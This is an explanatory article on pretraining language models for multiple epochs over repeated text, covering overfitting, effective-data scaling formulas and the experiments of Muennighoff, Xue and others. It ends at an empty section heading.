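# Training autoregressive language models on repeated data: overfitting, memorisation and how many epochs remain useful

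## What repeated data means and why models are trained on it

An autoregressive language model is a neural network that predicts each token (a short word or a fragment of a longer one) in a text from the tokens before it. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, developers run a very large amount of text through the network and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. When they have more computing power than text, they can run the same text through again. The model usually keeps improving for some time, but after a certain number of passes it gets worse at predicting other text while still getting better at predicting the text it was trained on. Since about 2019, researchers have been trying to find out when this decline begins and how much the earlier passes help.

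### Measuring prediction

Cross-entropy loss, perplexity and bits per byte all measure a model's prediction error, so lower is better. Cross-entropy loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61, so the loss over these two tokens is 2.65. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 14, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to pick evenly among 14 tokens. Both figures depend on how the tokenizer splits text into tokens. Researchers who want to compare models with different tokenizers therefore use bits per byte, which is the total loss in base-2 logarithms divided by the length of the text in bytes. If the two tokens above cover nine bytes, their total loss of 7.64 bits comes to 0.85 bits per byte.

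An epoch is one full pass over the training text. Four epochs over a corpus of one billion tokens make four billion training tokens, of which one billion are distinct. From the second pass on, it is important to distinguish training loss, the error on text the model has trained on, from held-out loss, the error on text kept out of training. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained a model of 511 million parameters for eight epochs on one billion tokens and found a gap of 0.10 bits per byte between the two. The gap alone doesn't show that repetition harmed the model, because its held-out loss was still about 0.10 bits per byte lower than with a single epoch.

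Overfitting begins when training loss keeps falling but held-out loss stops falling or rises. In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026), a model of 134 million parameters trained on a small corpus, 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text, reached its lowest held-out loss of 4.97 after about five epochs. By epoch 32 the loss had risen to 7.80, equivalent to an increase in perplexity from about 144 to about 2,400. These figures come from a single run, but a larger model trained on the same text followed nearly the same curve. Part of a network's improvement on its training text during this phase is superficial memorisation, meaning that it can reproduce the wording but can't use the content in another form.

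### Tokens, compute and the Chinchilla law

For a training run, N is the number of parameters, U the number of unique tokens in the corpus, R the number of epochs, and D the number of training tokens including repeats, so D = R × U when the whole corpus is repeated. R includes the first pass. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) and *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) count only the extra passes, so a run with three repetitions in their notation has R = 4 here.

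Training compute, in floating-point operations, is roughly C = 6ND. Each token takes about two operations per parameter in the forward pass and about four in the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters. A model with one billion parameters and four billion training tokens therefore needs about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. The formula does not depend on U, so training on a token for the fourth time takes as much compute as the first.

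How should a developer split a fixed C between a larger model and more text? Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind answered in 2022 by fitting a formula to the training loss of many runs, which in a single pass over new text is close to the held-out loss. The formula takes its name from Chinchilla, the model they built to test it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Lovelace and colleagues interpret E as the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove because language is not fully predictable, A/N^α as the loss added when the model is too small to represent the patterns in the text, and B/D^β as the loss added when there is too little text. A, B, E, α and β are fitted, and their values vary with the dataset and the training set-up. Chai and Xiong fitted the formula to their one-epoch runs and got α = 0.305 and β = 0.188, so doubling the parameters removes about 19% of the second term and doubling the text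 removes about 12% of the third. At a fixed compute C, doubling N halves D, so there is a best split, usually put at about 20 training tokens per parameter. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, at similar compute.

The law assumes that all D tokens are new, so setting D = RU for a repeated run treats a fourth pass over the data as equal to new text. Because the third term can only shrink as D grows, the formula cannot produce a loss that rises with more training, as the Korean models' loss did.

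### Two baselines

Whether repetition helped depends on the baseline. The same-data baseline is a model of the same size trained for one pass over the same U tokens, and it shows what the extra passes added. The fresh-data baseline is a model of the same size trained for one pass over D unique tokens, where D is the total number of tokens the repeated run processed. The repeated run and the fresh-data run both use 6ND of compute, so the difference between their results shows the effect of using old text in place of new. Chai and Xiong ran both for a model of about one billion parameters on text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

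| Run | Unique tokens (U) | Epochs (R) | Training tokens (D) | Compute (6ND) | Held-out loss, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-data baseline | 1 billion | 1 | 1 billion | 0.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.070 |
| Repeated | 1 billion | 4 | 4 billion | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.979 |
| Fresh-data baseline | 4 billion | 1 | 4 billion | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.955 |
| Repeated further | 1 billion | 16 | 16 billion | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.089 |

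The four-epoch run did clearly better than the same-data baseline, with a loss 0.091 lower, but slightly worse than the fresh-data baseline, with a loss 0.024 higher for the same compute. Three extra passes therefore gave 79% of the improvement that three billion new tokens gave. Chai and Xiong estimate that a repeated token in this run was worth about 0.59 of a fresh one, which makes four epochs over one billion tokens equal to about 2.8 billion tokens of effective data. This ratio is lower than 79% because loss falls more slowly as the amount of text grows. The 16-epoch run compares badly with either baseline, since it used 16 times the compute of a single pass and produced a worse model.

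Each row is a separate run, which matters because developers lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) towards the end of training, and much of the improvement comes then. The loss of a four-epoch run at the end of its first epoch is therefore a poor estimate of the loss a one-epoch run would reach, and comparisons that use it overstate the benefit of later epochs.

A team that already has all the Slovenian text it can find can't add fresh data, so only the same-data comparison is relevant to its decision. A team working in English usually has more web text available, though often of lower quality, so it should consider how its plan compares with training on fresh data.

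### Why developers repeat text

Pretraining compute is growing much faster than the supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that compute grows fourfold a year and web text by 3%. Over five years, those rates would multiply compute by about a thousand and increase text by 16%. *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (Xue, Fu et al., 2023) calculates that Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, needed 10.8 trillion tokens under the Chinchilla rule. It estimates the world's stock of high-quality text at around 9 trillion tokens, growing by 4–5% a year, and cites a forecast that new text might run out between 2023 and 2027.

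Estimates of this kind depend heavily on what counts as high quality. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pool of about 27 trillion unique tokens, three times the stock that Xue and colleagues assumed, although part of it is synthetic text. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI filtered 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents. Removing spam, documents of unusual length and text in languages other than English left 38.8 billion, and deduplication left 9.7 billion, under 4% of the original number. A team can therefore run out of text it is willing to train on long before it runs out of compute, even though other text remains available.

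Most languages already face a shortage of training text. Muennighoff and colleagues note that about 100 million tokens is the realistic supply for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian after filtering OSCAR, a multilingual web corpus. By their Chinchilla coefficients, a single pass over that much text suits a model of only 7 million parameters. Text in particular subject areas can also be scarce. The Olmo team's pool of mathematical web pages held 34 billion tokens, compared with 8.14 trillion tokens of general web text.

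Teams also repeat text by choice. If they want code, mathematics or the best-rated web pages to make up a larger share of training than they naturally would, they repeat those small sources and use the rest of the corpus once. This partial repetition can happen in a run that its developers describe as a single epoch.

Some repetition is accidental, because the web contains many copies of the same text. The Olmo team found that exact duplicates made up 67% of the documents that had passed its filters. Near-copies made up 23% of what remained, and passages that recurred across or within documents made up 14% of the text left after that. A team that skipped these steps would train on popular pages many times while believing that R was 1. Even careful deduplication can miss copies. The Olmo team searched for near-copies separately in each of 32 parts of its corpus, so two versions of a page in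 different parts could both survive.

### The early disagreement

Language models were once usually trained for many epochs. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (Komatsuzaki, 2019) lists 100 epochs for the first GPT, 40 for BERT (which fills in hidden words and is not autoregressive) and an estimated 20 or 100 for GPT-2. Komatsuzaki thought this was wasteful because collecting more web pages was cheap and training was expensive, and argued that developers should enlarge the corpus until no sample had to be repeated.

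The main test trained two versions of a 45-million-parameter model for 65,000 steps each. One made ten passes over 45 million tokens, and the other made a single pass over 450 million. The single-pass version matched the repeated version's best loss in 20,000 steps, a speedup of 3.3 times. The speedup was 1.9 times with 18 million parameters and 3.3 times with 128 million. Dropout, a form of regularisation that switches off random parts of the network during training, slowed the single-pass models down. These tests compared repeated data with fresh data under harsh conditions, with ten epochs and, in the main test, about one unique token per parameter.

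*Galactica* (Meta AI, 2022) seemed to show the opposite. The team trained five models, from 125 million to 120 billion parameters, on a curated scientific corpus for 450 billion tokens, or about 4.25 epochs. Held-out loss was still falling after four epochs at every size. The largest model first showed signs of overfitting at the start of the fifth epoch, when loss jumped on every source in the corpus, and the team stopped training there. The team also saw no harm from four passes on 57 tasks from BIG-bench, a general test collection with mostly non-scientific questions. It suspected that either the careful curation or the nature of scientific text was responsible, but left the question open.

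Muennighoff and colleagues pointed out that the Galactica team did not have a model trained for one epoch on 450 billion different tokens. Galactica's curves show that training through the fourth pass was better than stopping sooner, but they cannot show how much better fresh text would have been. Even as a comparison of different numbers of passes over the same data, the curves are imperfect, because they track single runs whose learning rate was still falling.

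The two results hardly conflict, because Komatsuzaki compared repeated text with new text, while the Galactica team compared later passes with earlier ones. The settings also had a similar ratio of unique tokens to parameters, which was about 0.9 for the 120-billion-parameter Galactica. Xue and colleagues still described the evidence as unclear in 2023, since Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested that repetition could be harmful and the Galactica results suggested the opposite. Muennighoff and colleagues ran the missing comparison with new data that year and found that training for about four epochs worked nearly as well as training on the same amount of new text.

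### Repetition in production models

Developers now routinely train large models on some text more than once, though this is seldom clear from the reported token count. The Olmo 3 models were trained for at most one epoch on a mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, but the mix itself contains copies. Repetition increased its code from 137 billion tokens to 409 billion, an average of about three passes, and its mathematical web pages from 34 billion to 152 billion, about four and a half passes. The team avoided repeating any domain more than roughly four to seven times. For web pages, it set the number of copies by quality score within each topic, up to a maximum of seven. In one example, the best 5% of pages appear seven times and the worst 40% not at all.

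Other teams have arrived at similar amounts of repetition by different methods. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, aimed for at most six repetitions of any source over a run of one trillion tokens, and gave its smaller sources the full six on the assumption that they were good. *K2-V2* (2025) uses the number of copies found on the web as a rough sign of quality. A document with two to five duplicates gets a weight of 3, and one with more than a thousand gets 10, though documents in the latter group make up less than 0.01% of the mix.

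Repeating an entire large corpus is less common. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two models, the larger with 20 billion parameters, trained on four passes over 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text, or 2.28 trillion tokens in total. The developers repeated the data because they had earlier found that several passes over good text can work better than one pass over a larger, lower-quality corpus. The larger model had about 28 unique tokens per parameter, roughly thirty times as many as the largest Galactica model.

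Teams differ in how much they disclose about repetition. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, document a run of about 27 trillion tokens and list the number of epochs for every source, including those they left out. They raised the share of German to 15.3% of the pool for the last main stage, and training went through that pool slightly more than once. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) gives no repeat counts, but it describes extensive deduplication to prevent memorisation, and BPE dropout, which randomly varies how words split into tokens, to reduce overfitting to frequent patterns.

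None of these teams can say how much repetition harmed their models. Measuring that would require training a second model of the same size on as many tokens without the copies, and pretraining already took over 90% of the compute used to build Olmo 3. Developers repeat a source because they think it is better than the alternatives, so a good final score reflects both the benefit of better text and any harm from the copies.

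The Olmo team chose its source proportions with the help of proxy models of 30 million parameters, each trained on 3 billion tokens. These runs were too short to exhaust the pool of 34 billion mathematics tokens, so the experiments that favoured mathematics did not include the repetition that the final mixture required. The limit of seven repeats came from separate tests, and the team cites Muennighoff and colleagues for the general principle that returns diminish after a few repeats.

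The Laguna developers come closest to reporting harm from repetition. After training their M.1 model on a mixture designed by hand, they named excessive repetition of high-value subsets as one of its two bottlenecks. They then loosened their web filter to keep more varied text, added synthetic rephrasings on a large scale and automated the choice of mixture. Because they made these changes together, it is unclear how much of any improvement came from repeating less.

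## Experiments that repeat the whole corpus

The most direct experiments train a model on a fixed corpus for many epochs and record its held-out loss. Two influential studies from 2023 had conflicting results. Muennighoff and colleagues found that training for four epochs worked almost as well as training on new text, while Xue and colleagues found that repetition made models clearly worse. The two studies used different kinds of model and very different amounts of text per parameter.

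### The typical course of a run

Held-out loss usually falls for several epochs, levels off and then climbs, while training loss keeps falling. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained next-token models on fixed samples of FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. For a fixed model size and 10 million to 100 million unique tokens, held-out loss was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 epochs. On a fixed sample, larger models reached their lowest held-out loss in fewer epochs.

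In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million parameters for 100 epochs on a corpus of 75 million tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model of that size should be trained on about 3 billion tokens. Held-out loss reached its minimum of 4.015 at epoch 16, then rose steadily for the remaining 84 epochs and ended well above its level after one epoch. The team skipped the usual reduction in learning rate at the end of training, so a run planned to stop at epoch 16 with that reduction would probably have reached a loss somewhat below 4.015.

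Early passes help because most of what the network learns from the training text, such as grammar and common phrases, also reduces error on other text. After enough passes, the remaining training error lies mostly in details specific to a single document, such as an unusual name. The network can still reduce that error by raising the probability of the exact word that came next, but this takes probability away from words that would be right in other documents. The loss on those documents can then rise sharply. For example, if the probability of the correct token drops from 0.1 to 0.01, the cross-entropy loss on that token doubles from 2.3 to 4.6.

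Researchers can measure this curve by following one long run, as Chen and colleagues did, or by training a separate model for each number of epochs and comparing the final losses. Separate runs need far more compute, but they avoid the misleading mid-run losses described earlier.

### Equal compute with less and less text

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to about 9 billion parameters and up to 900 billion training tokens. All used the GPT-2 architecture and trained on subsets of C4, a filtered English web corpus. The subsets were nested, so each larger one contained all the smaller ones. The researchers reshuffled the data after every epoch and lowered the learning rate tenfold over each run. They never stopped a run early, because they also wanted to see how far overfitting would go. Every model had a dropout rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.1,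 so the results apply to repetition with some regularisation.

The first design held compute fixed at each of three budgets. For each budget, the team chose the model size that the Chinchilla rule recommends for a single pass, about 20 tokens per parameter. It then trained eight models of that size on the same total number of tokens, each with less unique text and more epochs than the last. The middle columns of the table show unique tokens in billions.

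| Epochs | 2.8B parameters, 55B training tokens | 4.2B parameters, 84B training tokens | 8.7B parameters, 178B training tokens | Unique tokens per parameter, about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 84 | 178 | 20 |
| 2 | 28 | 42 | 88 | 10 |
| 3 | 18 | 28 | 58 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 14 | 21 | 44 | 5 |
| 5 | 11 | 17 | 35 | 4 |
| 7 | 9 | 12 | 25 | 3 |
| 14 | 4 | 6 | 13 | 1.4 |
| 44 | 1.25 | 1.9 | 4 | 0.45 |

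The single-epoch run in each column is the fresh-data baseline for the seven runs below it. It had the lowest loss at every size, but runs with a few epochs came very close. The 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a final held-out loss 0.5% higher than the one trained once on 178 billion tokens, a difference of roughly 0.01 at a loss of about 2.3 or 2.4. Scores on language tasks did not differ significantly up to about four epochs.

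This result is the basis for the common claim that a model loses nothing by training for four epochs on the same data. It comes from a single pair of runs at the largest model size, although the two smaller sizes showed the same pattern. It also depends on the models having about five unique tokens per parameter. In Chai and Xiong's comparison, at about one unique token per parameter, the gap was 2.5%, five times as large.

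The team ran the same three sets of experiments on OSCAR, which is noisier than C4 and contains more duplicates. As before, repeating the data a few times made a negligible difference to the loss, and repeating it many times made the loss worse.

Returns shrink beyond four epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues estimate that meaningful gains end at around 16 epochs, using a formula fitted to their runs in which a repeated token loses value with each pass. They had no fixed-compute runs between 14 and 44 epochs, so they could not measure exactly where the gains end. For a 4.2-billion-parameter model with 12 billion unique tokens, they describe further repetition as worthless by 40 epochs, or 480 billion training tokens.

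Another pair of runs tested how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and epochs when the text is limited to 25 billion tokens. The Chinchilla rule, applied as if repeated text were new, gave the 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for 7.1 epochs, which finished with a loss of 2.376. The team's own formula gave a 6.3-billion-parameter model trained for 9.7 epochs, which finished with a loss of 2.359. The gain is small, but the smaller model also takes less compute to run.

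### Runs that get worse

In the fixed-compute experiment, the held-out loss of all three 44-epoch models fell at first, then began rising midway through training and kept rising, even though the learning rate was decreasing as planned. Their training loss kept falling. Muennighoff and colleagues found that models with less unique text had lower training loss, so they judged models only by held-out loss.

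Muennighoff and colleagues' fitted formula greatly underestimates the final loss of these failed runs, because under it repeated text can stop helping but can never increase the loss. They defended this choice by noting that a developer can avoid the increase by stopping training earlier. They also suspected that better regularisation would make the loss level off instead of rising.

A run can recover from a jump in held-out loss at the start of a new epoch. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for seven epochs on OSCAR showed such jumps at the start of its third and fourth epochs, and each time the loss soon resumed its smooth decline. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore suggested that the Galactica team, which stopped training its largest model after a jump at the start of the fifth epoch, could have gained by continuing.

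This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The jumps appeared only at the largest size, where the team measured the loss on 2.1 million held-out tokens at a time, compared with 105 million for the smaller models. The team thinks this small sample contributed to the jumps. Their OSCAR model also had about three unique tokens per parameter, while Galactica had fewer than one and was therefore closer to the conditions in which the 44-epoch runs failed.

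### A fixed corpus with more and more compute

In their second design, Muennighoff and colleagues fixed the corpus and increased the compute. They trained 93 models on 100 million tokens, 34 on 400 million and 37 on 1.5 billion, varying the number of parameters and epochs, and compared the results with the same-data baseline.

On 100 million tokens, the 7-million-parameter model that the Chinchilla rule recommends had a loss of 8.10 after one pass, while the best model in the sweep reached 3.72. The corresponding losses were 6.10 and 3.26 with 400 million tokens, and 4.36 and 2.86 with 1.5 billion. On the smallest corpus, the best results came from models with 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs as the one-pass optimum.

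The authors estimate that these models needed about 7,000 times as much compute, which seems too high. A model with 146 million parameters did best at 59 epochs, and by the formula C = 6ND this takes about 1,200 times the compute of training a 7-million-parameter model for one epoch. Even training a model with 60 times the parameters for 60 times the epochs would take only 3,600 times the compute.

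The one-pass baseline also makes repetition look better than it is. A loss of 8.10 corresponds to a perplexity of about 3,300, so the baseline model had learned very little. Models of this size processed 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update, so one pass over 100 million tokens took only about 190 updates. Some of the improvement from later epochs therefore probably came from having enough updates to learn at all, and smaller batches might have provided part of it within a single epoch.

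Training past the best point made the models worse. To check whether duplicates within the 100 million tokens affected the result, the team also trained the 146-million-parameter model on a heavily deduplicated version of C4. The model did best at 59 epochs on both versions. Even in runs of more than 1,700 epochs, the damage was moderate, with final losses no higher than about 4.1. The Korean model described earlier deteriorated far more within 32 epochs. The dropout and the falling learning rate may explain part of this difference.

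The loss did not always rise steadily after the minimum. For models with 14, 44 and 83 million parameters, it was higher in runs of 200 epochs and lower again in longer runs. This is double descent, which researchers have also observed in other neural networks as training time grows. A bad result at one epoch count therefore does not prove that every longer run will be worse, although a developer would rarely want to pay for a longer run.

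Too many parameters can raise held-out loss even when no data is repeated. The team trained models of various sizes on 100 million tokens for a single epoch, and those with more than 2 billion parameters had a much higher held-out loss than those with 200 million to 1 billion. Scaling the learning rate and initial weights to model size with µP, a standard recipe, did not prevent this and raised the loss. When a large model does badly on a small, repeated corpus, its size may therefore be part of the reason.

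### T5 models at 64 and 256 epochs

Xue and colleagues studied T5, an encoder-decoder model. One part of the network reads a passage with short stretches of text removed, and another part writes the missing stretches. Unlike an autoregressive language model, T5 can use the words on both sides of a gap. They measured how often a model correctly predicted the masked tokens in held-out C4 text, so higher scores are better. By default, they used no dropout or weight decay.

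The main experiment used T5-Base (247 million parameters), T5-Large (783 million) and T5-XL (2.8 billion). Every run trained on 2³⁵ tokens in total, about 34 billion. These were either 2³⁵ unique tokens seen once, 2²⁹ tokens (537 million) seen 64 times, or 2²⁷ tokens (134 million) seen 256 times. The three runs at each model size used the same compute, so the first was the fresh-data baseline for the other two.

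Models did worse when trained on repeated text, and the drop was greater for larger models. T5-Base reached 64.6% accuracy when trained on fresh text and 61.7% after 256 epochs on the smallest corpus. Despite using far more compute, T5-XL trained on 2²⁷ tokens did worse than T5-Large trained on four times as many (2²⁹).

The number of epochs alone could not explain the damage. The team trained one model on 2²⁷ tokens and another on 2²⁹, repeating each corpus the same number of times. The model with the smaller corpus overfitted strongly, while the accuracy of the model with the larger corpus did not decline. The first test used a larger batch for the larger corpus, but a second test with equal batch sizes gave nearly the same result.

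#### Parameters and computation

A larger model has more parameters and also does more computation per token, so Xue and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. They first varied the parameters while keeping computation roughly equal. They halved the parameters by using each trainable layer twice, and doubled them by using a mixture-of-experts model, which has several alternative sub-networks in some layers and activates only a few of them for each token. Repetition harmed the model with half the parameters least and the mixture-of-experts model most.

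A further experiment kept the number of parameters roughly constant and reused layers to increase the computation to two and four times the original. Accuracy improved slightly and the degradation did not clearly increase. The degradation therefore increased with the number of parameters, which fits the idea that a network with more parameters can store more of the training text.

Two further comparisons support this. A mixture-of-experts model with 701 million parameters overfitted in almost the same way as an ordinary model with 784 million, while using 39% of the computation. Models with 2.4 and 2.8 billion parameters also followed similar curves. However, a mixture-of-experts model with 64 sub-networks per layer did not reproduce the behaviour of T5-XL well. The paper suggests that very sparse models may leave some of their parameters undertrained.

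#### Better text and a mixed objective

The Galactica team had suggested that careful curation might explain why its models tolerated four epochs. Xue and colleagues tested this by training T5 on 2²⁷ tokens of Wikipedia, which they treated as high-quality text, for as many steps as in the C4 run. Accuracy on masked tokens is hard to compare between corpora, so they fine-tuned the models on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. Repetition lowered the SQuAD score by 2.3 points for the Wikipedia model and 1.9 points for the C4 model. This difference is smaller than the variation between fine-tuning runs, which was around a point, so the higher-quality text gave no visible protection against repetition.

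However, the experiment does not refute the Galactica team's suggestion. It tested Wikipedia at 256 epochs, while Galactica's training stopped soon after four, and text that helps a model tolerate four epochs might not help at 256. Xue and colleagues proposed another explanation, that the Galactica team had used dropout.

They also tried UL2, a training objective that mixes next-token prediction with filling in masked text, hoping that more varied tasks would slow memorisation, but it had the opposite effect. With 2²⁷ tokens repeated 256 times, T5-Base's accuracy did not fall during training on the ordinary masked objective, but it began to fall early with UL2. Repetition lowered the UL2 model's SQuAD score by 2.5 points. Accuracies under the two objectives are not directly comparable, so the useful evidence is the shape of the curves and the larger drop on SQuAD. They concluded that UL2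 speeds up learning and, when text is scarce, memorisation too.

#### How far the results apply to autoregressive models

These epoch counts may not carry over to autoregressive models, because T5 uses a masked objective. As a check, Xue and colleagues trained a decoder-only model, the architecture that most autoregressive language models use, on C4 alongside the usual encoder-decoder and a decoder-only mixture-of-experts model. The encoder-decoder was clearly better than the plain decoder-only model, but the mixture-of-experts model nearly matched the encoder-decoder, which had about as many parameters. They inferred that architecture matters less than the training objective.

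All three models in this check were trained to fill in masked stretches, though, rather than to predict the next token. The check therefore supports the claim that the two architectures behave alike, but it doesn't show whether next-token training overfits at the same speed. The early decline under UL2, which includes next-token prediction, suggests that next-token training may overfit sooner, but UL2 mixes several tasks, so the decline may have another cause.

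### Why the two findings are compatible

The two studies reached different conclusions mostly because they differed in the number of epochs and the amount of text per parameter. The choice of baseline does not explain the difference, because both studies compared repeated text with fresh text at equal compute.

| Experiment | Unique tokens per parameter | Epochs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues, 8.7B parameters | 5 | 4 | Loss 0.5% above the fresh-data baseline |
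| Muennighoff and colleagues, 8.7B parameters | 0.46 | 44 | Held-out loss rises midway through the run |
| Xue and colleagues, T5-Base | 0.54 | 256 | Accuracy 2.9 points below the fresh-data baseline |
| Xue and colleagues, T5-XL | 0.05 | 256 | Worse than T5-Large with four times the text |
| Chen and colleagues, 150M parameters | 0.5 | 100 | Lowest loss at epoch 16, then a steady rise |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, 146M parameters | 0.7 | 59 | Best number of epochs for this model and corpus |

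The finding that four epochs do almost no harm comes from models with about five unique tokens per parameter. The repeated runs of Xue and colleagues started at 64 epochs, and the model with the most data for its size had about two unique tokens per parameter. The two studies have similar settings only at about half a unique token per parameter and dozens of epochs or more, where repetition did harm in both. Xue and colleagues expected it to do much less harm in more typical conditions, such as a trillion tokens repeated ten times.

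"Degradation" also refers to two different results. A model can end up worse than one trained on fresh text while still improving on its own repeated text, as T5-Base did on the masked objective. The 44-epoch models of Muennighoff and colleagues instead lost ability they had gained earlier in the run. Only the second result gives a team with no more text a reason to stop training.

The number of epochs and the number of unique tokens per parameter do not fully predict the result of training on repeated data. Three of the autoregressive models in the table had between 0.46 and 0.7 unique tokens per parameter, but one did best at 59 epochs, another reached its minimum loss at epoch 16, and the third failed in a run of 44. Chai and Xiong fitted a rule to their own models that puts the best number of epochs at about 4.5 × (U/N)^0.51, where U/N is the number of unique tokens per parameter. For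 the 8.7-billion-parameter model with 44 billion tokens, the rule gives about ten epochs, so four would indeed be safe. For the models with 0.5 to 0.7 tokens per parameter, it gives only three or four, far below the 16 and 59 that the other teams observed.

One likely reason is that the number of updates per epoch differed between the experiments. On 100 million tokens, the 146-million-parameter model made about 190 updates per epoch and about 11,000 over its best run. The 44-epoch models made between 1,200 and 1,900 updates per epoch and at least 52,000 in total, so they had far more opportunity to fit the details of their text. Muennighoff and colleagues kept most training settings fixed and warned that the returns from extra epochs may depend heavily on them. They expected, for example, that a higher learning rate would make returns diminish sooner. Chen and colleagues used a peak rate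 three times as high.

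## Formulas fitted to the experiments

Researchers fit a formula to many small runs and use it to predict the loss of a larger one, since a team can't train several hundred versions of a large model to find the best number of epochs. The Chinchilla law predicts loss poorly when text repeats, because it counts repeated tokens as new ones. Effective-data formulas count repeated tokens as a smaller number of new ones. Additive-penalty formulas count them in full and add a separate penalty for overfitting. The two corrections have led to opposite advice on whether extra compute should go to more epochs or to a larger model.

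### The effective-data formula

Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that each pass over a text is worth a fixed fraction, 1 − δ, of the pass before it. If δ is 0, a repeated token is as good as a new one, and if δ is 1, it is worthless. The effective data D′, meaning the amount of new text that would have the same value as R passes over U tokens, is then a geometric series:

D′ = U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + … + (1 − δ)^(R−1)U

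Summing the series and writing k for (1 − δ)/δ gives D′ = U + U·k·(1 − (1 − δ)^(R−1)). When δ is small, 1 − δ is close to e^(−1/k), which leads to the published form:

D′ = U + U·k·(1 − e^(−(R−1)/k))

The approximation is close to the exact series. With δ = 0.25 and five epochs, the series gives 3.05 epochs of new text and the published form gives 3.21. Replacing D with D′ in the Chinchilla law gives the predicted loss.

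The fit gave k = 15.4, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before. With k rounded to 15, four epochs count as 3.7 epochs of new text, 16 epochs as 10.5 and 40 epochs as 14.9. The total never exceeds 16, however many times the data is repeated. The sixteenth pass still adds the equivalent of 0.38 epochs of new text, so the commonly stated limit of 16 epochs is a convention for where returns become poor, not the point where gains end. Going from 16 to 40 epochs takes 2.5 times the compute and reduces the data term of the loss by about 12%.

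A matching formula discounts parameters. In the Chinchilla law, growing a model from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers the loss by the same amount whether the corpus holds one token or a billion, which can't be right. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore defined N₀ as the model size that suits a single pass over U tokens, about 0.051 parameters per token, and discounted everything above it:

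N′ = N₀ + N₀·m·(1 − e^(−(N/N₀ − 1)/m))

The fit gave m = 5.3. For a corpus of 44 billion tokens, N₀ is about 2.2 billion. A model with 8.7 billion parameters then counts as one with 7.2 billion, and no model counts as having more than about 14 billion parameters.

Together, the two formulas predict that this model's loss will be about 0.7% higher after four epochs on 44 billion tokens than after one epoch on 178 billion. The measured gap was 0.5%. Most of the predicted gap comes from the discount on parameters, not the discount on repeated text.

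### How well the runs determine k

The value of 15 depends heavily on how one sets up the fit. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted several versions to the same 182 runs on C4. Lovelace and colleagues later fitted the data formula to their own FineWeb runs and refitted it to the C4 runs. The last three columns of the table, calculated from each k, are in epochs of new text.

| Runs and version of the formula | k | 4 epochs count as | 16 epochs count as | Upper limit |
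|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4, discount on repeats only | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| C4, discount on repeats and parameters (the published version) | 15.4 | 3.7 | 10.6 | 16.4 |
| C4, the same with the series summed exactly | 95 | 3.9 | 14.8 | 96 |
| C4, discount on repeats only, new baseline | 23.8 | 3.8 | 12.1 | 24.8 |
| FineWeb, discount on repeats only | 7.8 | 3.5 | 7.6 | 8.8 |

The exact series fitted the 182 runs slightly better than the published approximation, with an R² (the share of the variation in loss that a formula accounts for) of 0.81 against 0.78. It implies that repeated text keeps its value about six times as long, but offsets this by discounting parameters much more heavily. Most of the heavily repeated runs in the C4 data also had too many parameters for their corpus, so a formula can fit a poor result as the effect of either.

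In every version of the formula except the one that discounts repeated data most, four epochs are equivalent to 3.5 to 3.9 epochs of new text. The versions differ widely at 16 epochs, and the upper limit is almost unknown.

### Runs that the formula cannot describe

D′ always rises with R, so the predicted loss can only fall or level off, and it never exceeds the loss of a single epoch on the same text. Chai and Xiong found that about a quarter of their repeated runs with a one-epoch counterpart ended with a higher loss than that counterpart.

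Because of this restriction, Muennighoff and colleagues excluded runs from the fit if extra epochs or parameters had done harm. They also excluded most cases of double descent. They could not find every harmed run, because for some corpora they had trained only one model and couldn't tell whether its loss was already past the minimum. They fitted another formula, which does allow for harm, to 296 runs, 114 more than in the main fit. The main fit's R² of 0.78 therefore describes how well the formula matches runs that mostly did not overfit.

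The alternative formula shrinks the exponents α and β as the numbers of parameters and epochs become excessive. When β reaches zero, more data no longer reduces the loss. In the fitted formula, this happened at about 26,500 repetitions, far more than in any run, and returns diminished too slowly at ordinary epoch counts. The researchers abandoned the formula and relied instead on the argument that a developer can stop training earlier.

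That argument is weaker than it looks. A run halted partway through its learning-rate schedule ends up worse than one planned to be short, so a developer needs to know in advance where the rise begins.

### The additive-penalty law

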